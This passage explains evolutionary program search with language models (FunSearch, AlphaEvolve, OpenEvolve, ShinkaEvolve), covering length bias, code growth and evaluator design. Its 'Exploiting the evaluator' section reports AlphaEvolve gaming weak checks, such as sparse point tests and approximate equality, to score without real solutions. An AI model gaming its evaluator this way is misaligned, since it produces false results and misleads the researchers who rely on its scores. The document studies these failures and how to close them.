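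Suppose a program should output true only when all 50 of its inputs are true, and it is scored on 1,000 random tests. A program that checks only 15 of the inputs outputs true on about one random test in 33,000, so it has a 97% chance of passing all 1,000. If it passes, a length rule would rank it above the correct program, which has to check all 50 inputs. Random held-out tests would rarely reveal the error. If the inputs were safety checks that must all succeed before a machine starts, the shorter program would ignore 35 of them.

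The problem gets worse if the program can also negate inputs. "Input 1 is true and input 1 is false" is never true, so a program with only that condition always outputs false. This is wrong for only one of the 2<sup>50</sup> (about 10<sup>15</sup>) input combinations, and hardly any random test set would include it.

A deliberately chosen test set removes both programs. Lissovoi and Oliveto describe a set with one case per input, where only that input is false, plus *n* + 1 copies of the case where all inputs are true. With 50 inputs, the set has 101 cases. The program that checks 15 inputs fails 35 of them, and the one that always outputs false fails 51. With test sets of this kind, the simple algorithms find the exact program after an expected number of evaluations proportional to *n* log *n*, without a preference for short programs.

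## Program evolution with language models

Most random changes to a program do nothing or break it. Newer systems instead use a large language model, a neural network trained on text and code, to read one or more existing programs and write a new version. The rest of the loop is the same, though researchers now usually call the fitness function an evaluator.

Programs written by language models nearly always run. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) took 36 points at which a search had reached a new best score and gave a model the same prompt from each point ten more times. In the median case, every reply was a working program that the evaluator accepted. The replies almost never matched the original program, but they typically recovered about three quarters of its score. In AI Programmer, by contrast, most programs in the first generation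 failed as soon as they ran.

A designer can put a requirement in the prompt as well as in the score. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 mathematical problems. One task was to build a small set of points with a certain property inside a grid of *q*² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out only about *q* log *q* of the points. When the prompt mentioned that leaving out about *q*<sup>3/2</sup> was possible, which is far more for large *q*, it soon found sets that did so. Both runs used the same scoring function. A prompt can therefore change what the model writes, but selection still depends on the evaluator, so ignoring the prompt hurts a program's chances only if it lowers the score.

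### FunSearch and its preference for short parents

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, the forerunner of AlphaEvolve. A person writes most of the program, and the search evolves one function inside it.

In the cap set problem, for example, the aim is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line, where every coordinate is 0, 1 or 2. The fixed code repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't break this rule. The evolved function only sets the priorities, so even a bad function produces a legal set, though a small one.

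Each prompt shows the model two earlier versions of the function, with the lower-scoring one first, and asks for the next version. FunSearch chooses these parents as follows:

1. It picks one of several separate populations, called islands, at random.
2. It groups the island's programs so that all members of a group have the same score on every input, then picks a group, favouring high scores.
3. It picks a program from that group, favouring short ones.

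A group with score *s* is picked with probability proportional to *e*<sup>*s*/*T*</sup>, where *T* is a setting called the temperature. In a draw between two groups scoring 10 and 9, the higher-scoring group is picked 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 0.5, compared with 53% under roulette selection. FunSearch repeatedly lowers *T* as an island fills up, then resets *T* to its starting value.

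For the length rule, let *L<sub>i</sub>* be the number of characters in program *i*, and *L*<sub>min</sub> and *L*<sub>max</sub> the shortest and longest lengths in the group. The program's chance of being picked is proportional to

exp(−(*L<sub>i</sub>* − *L*<sub>min</sub>) / (*L*<sub>max</sub> *T*<sub>program</sub>))

where *T*<sub>program</sub> is a separate temperature. (This is a corrected version. The published formula uses negative lengths, which makes its denominator negative, so read literally it would favour long programs. The text says clearly that it should favour short ones.)

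When FunSearch chooses between programs of 300 and 600 characters in the same group at a sampling temperature of 1, it picks the shorter one 62% of the time. Even a huge program keeps more than a third of the shortest one's chance of being picked, because the length penalty in the exponent always stays below 1 at that temperature. A lower temperature would strengthen the preference for shorter programs.

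This is a soft version of breaking ties by length, and it is more cautious than the usual tie-breaker because programs must tie on every input, not just in total. A shorter length therefore can't make up for a lower score. It can still help a program that is wrong only on inputs outside the scoring set, since that program may share a group with a correct one.

FunSearch's rule favoring shorter programs counts characters, so deleting a comment or shortening a variable name helps as much as deleting useless code of the same length. The rule affects only the choice of parents. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the worse half of its islands and restarts each from the best program on a surviving island. If several programs tie for best, it takes the oldest, regardless of length.

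Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that a bias towards concise programs helped FunSearch with large problems. For example, FunSearch found a program only a few lines long that produces a set of 237,984 vectors. The code was also readable enough for the researchers to notice that one evolved function treated certain coordinates alike. They restricted the search to sets with that symmetry and raised a lower bound in the cap set problem from 2.2184 to 2.2202.

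The sampling rule may be only part of the explanation, since the researchers also point out that language models tend to write code like the human code they learned from. They put their tests of FunSearch's separate components in an appendix, and the main article gives no figure for a search without the length preference.

### What later systems do about length

FunSearch evolved functions of up to about 20 lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor that can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve usually prompts the model for a list of replacements, each with a passage to remove and the text to replace it. For short programs, or when a small change isn't enough, it can prompt for a complete rewrite.

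When a language model edits a program through replacements, unused lines stay unless the model removes them, while in a full rewrite they survive only if the model writes them out again. Rewrites could therefore be better at clearing junk, but they also give the model more chances to lose something useful.

Novikov and colleagues describe an option in which another language model grades programs on a quality that is hard to program into the evaluator, such as simplicity. The search can use the grade as an extra score or discard programs that fail. They don't describe a standing preference for shorter programs. They report that optimising several scores often improves the one that matters most, perhaps because the prompts then contain more varied programs, but they don't give separate results for simplicity.

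Length can also be used to keep the programs in a search diverse. AlphaEvolve's store of programs draws on MAP-Elites, a method that divides programs into cells by chosen properties and keeps the best program in each cell. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of such properties. This differs from a length bonus because programs compete only with others in the same cell. If one cell holds programs of up to 100 lines and another holds those of 101 to 200, a 60-line program doesn't displace a 150-line program with the same score.

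Other users sort the archive by properties unrelated to length. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for quantum error-correcting codes with OpenEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. The evolved programs propose candidate codes for grids of many sizes. The archive sorts the programs by how many grids yield a code that stores at least eight logical qubits, and by the total number of such codes they produce. Neither count falls if a program also proposes a thousand useless candidates, so surplus output survives, as it does under a partial-output score. It matters less here because the evaluator separates the good candidates from the bad before anyone uses them.

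*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) introduces another open-source system, designed to need fewer samples from the language model. It lists three innovations: a new way of sampling parents, a filter that rejects programs too similar to existing ones, and a method for choosing among several language models. None of these is a length rule. The filter might reject a copy of a program with one useless line added, but it could accept a copy with a long new branch that does nothing, because the added code could make the program look novel.

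Longer programs now give the model more text to process, even where no rule penalises length, because the prompt includes the parent programs. Pelleriti and colleagues found that searches on programming-contest problems used about 2.8 times as much prompt text as searches on mathematical problems, because the contest programs were much longer from the start.

### How much the programs grow

Pelleriti and colleagues recorded 121 searches on 16 tasks, using five language models and four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Each search ran for 100 iterations. They compared the length of the best program so far with that of the starting program.

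| Task type | Lines of code, final against start | Numerical constants, final against start | Edits between start and final program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, in Python | 1.33 times | 1.70 times | 6 |
| Contest problems, in C++ | about 1.0 times | about 1.0 times | 4 |

All the figures are medians. These programs grew far less than Langdon's trees, but the trees had hundreds of generations to grow. The typical winner here was only a few edits away from its starting program, since most of the 100 iterations went into branches that did not lead to the winner. Growth of a third over six edits is about 5% per edit. At that rate, a chain of 100 edits would make a program more than 100 times as long. Growth may well level off long before that, but these runs are too short to tell.

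The figures also cover only the best program at each point. Ratle and Sebag found that the best program can stay small while the rest of the population bloats.

Programs may also grow for different reasons when a language model edits them. If the model's edits take account of what the code does, they should break less working code than random crossover does, so spare code should be less useful as protection. But if the model tends to add more code than it removes, programs will grow even without selection, as they do under a mutation operator with the same bias.

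Language models can also delete code, however. In one search, the task was to place points so that the smallest triangle they formed was as large as possible. The model deleted the program's entire final phase, and the score rose by 0.067. The same edit also changed several numerical settings, so the deletion may not have caused the rise.

Pelleriti and colleagues did not count unused code or compare searches with and without a length penalty, so the 33% growth could be useful code, junk or both. Their closest evidence is a test of 36 programs taken from the middle of searches. They kept each program's structure fixed and tuned its numerical constants with a standard method, allowing 24 evaluations per program. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score at the end of the search, and 13 matched or beat it. In those 13 cases, any code the search added later wasn't needed to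 reach its final score. The later code may still have done something, and tuning the final programs might have raised their scores too.

The searches also often restored code they had deleted. About 30% of the lines added in a typical search had been deleted earlier in the same lineage, usually about five iterations before. In one case the model replaced a cooling rate of 0.99992 with 0.99988, later restored the old value, then deleted and restored it again. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the 30% as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments and spacing. These repeated edits are wasted effort rather than unused code, since a restored line may be essential to the program.

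### Exploiting the evaluator

In AlphaEvolve's standard mode for mathematical problems, the evolved program is a search method. It gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for a good mathematical object, and its score is the score of the best one it finds. Failed attempts and clumsy code don't lower the score unless they use up time. This is reasonable when the user wants the object and will throw the program away, though the check on the object is then the only safeguard.

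Georgiev and colleagues report that this check sometimes failed. They describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions. One source of loopholes was testing a condition only at separate points when it should hold everywhere, such as the condition that a function is never negative.

Suppose the evaluator tests whether a function stays at or above zero by checking it at *x* = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function cos(200π*x*) equals 1 at all of these points but falls to −1 halfway between them. The check covers too little of the function, just as AI Programmer's score covers too little of the output. A finer grid would catch this function but could miss one that oscillates faster. A safer check also limits how steep the function can be. If the slope never exceeds *K* in magnitude and the points are *h* apart, values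 of at least *Kh*/2 at all the points guarantee that the function doesn't go below zero between them.

Checking only for approximate equality can leave a similar gap. In a blog post about the project, *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao recalls asking AlphaEvolve for polygons in which every corner has four other corners at equal distances from it. The first version of the evaluator accepted distances that were only approximately equal. Eight corners in two tight clusters of four can easily pass such a check, because each corner is almost the same distance from all four corners in the opposite cluster, and tightening the clusters makes the error as small as the evaluator requires. Exact arithmetic would close this gap by rejecting nearly equal distances. Tao adds that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good" at finding such exploits.

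Novikov and colleagues looked for faster ways to multiply matrices and gave higher scores to methods that needed fewer multiplications. A method with slightly wrong coefficients might look correct within a small error, so they rounded every coefficient to the nearest whole or half number before testing the method. They also prompted the model for programs that would produce nearly whole numbers. The search found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method.

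Exact checks often give less guidance than approximate ones. Georgiev and colleagues studied how to arrange cylinders so that they all touch each other. They scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting the pairs that touch, and made faster progress. The final answer still needs an exact test for contact, just as text scored on a graded scale needs a final exact test.

No set of tests can prove a claim about infinitely many cases. Some of the evolved programs were supposed to build a good set of points for every prime number of a certain kind, but the evaluator could try only some of those primes. Georgiev and colleagues therefore asked another AI system to derive a formula for the size of each set, and compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one instance they also had the proof translated into Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

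Evaluator faults continued to turn up in 2026. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a search for formulas that rank singularities, the points where a curve or surface isn't smooth. Some formulas appeared to get perfect scores only because the tests were weak or the scoring was defective. The researchers could spot these cases because AlphaEvolve's interface let them inspect the results. The model had no permission to edit the scoring code, so it couldn't raise scores that way, but a formula can still score well because of a fault in that code.

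Finding such faults takes time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and ways of scoring that led the search to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues say preparing a problem usually took up to a few hours. Both can be true because writing an evaluator is much faster than discovering what it fails to check.

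### Good code for the wrong tests

The contest problems in Pelleriti and colleagues' collection have public tests, which guided the search, and private ones, which decide the real result. The researchers also scored the starting and final programs on the private tests for 30 combinations of system and problem.

| System | Cases scored | Better on both sets | Better in public, worse in private | No change in private |
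|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| GEPA | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| OpenEvolve | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

In nine of the 30 cases, the search raised the program's public score but made it do worse on the private tests. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. There are too few cases per system to rank the systems, and Pelleriti and colleagues found that the choice of problem predicted overfitting better than the choice of system.

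This is ordinary overfitting, which held-out tests also exposed in evolved BF programs, but it is harder to see in code written by a language model. Anyone who knows BF can see that `><` is useless. A language model is more likely to leave behind code that looks sensible, such as a safety check that never triggers or a backup method that never beats the main one.

The comments can make this worse. In the search that tried to enlarge the smallest triangle, one version restarted its calculation 35 times, with a comment that more restarts would help it escape poor solutions. The next version cut the number to 25, with a comment about balancing restarts against the length of each run. Both explanations sound reasonable, but neither is evidence that the number was a good choice. To find out, someone would have to change only that number and rerun the program, preferably on tests the search hasn't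 used.
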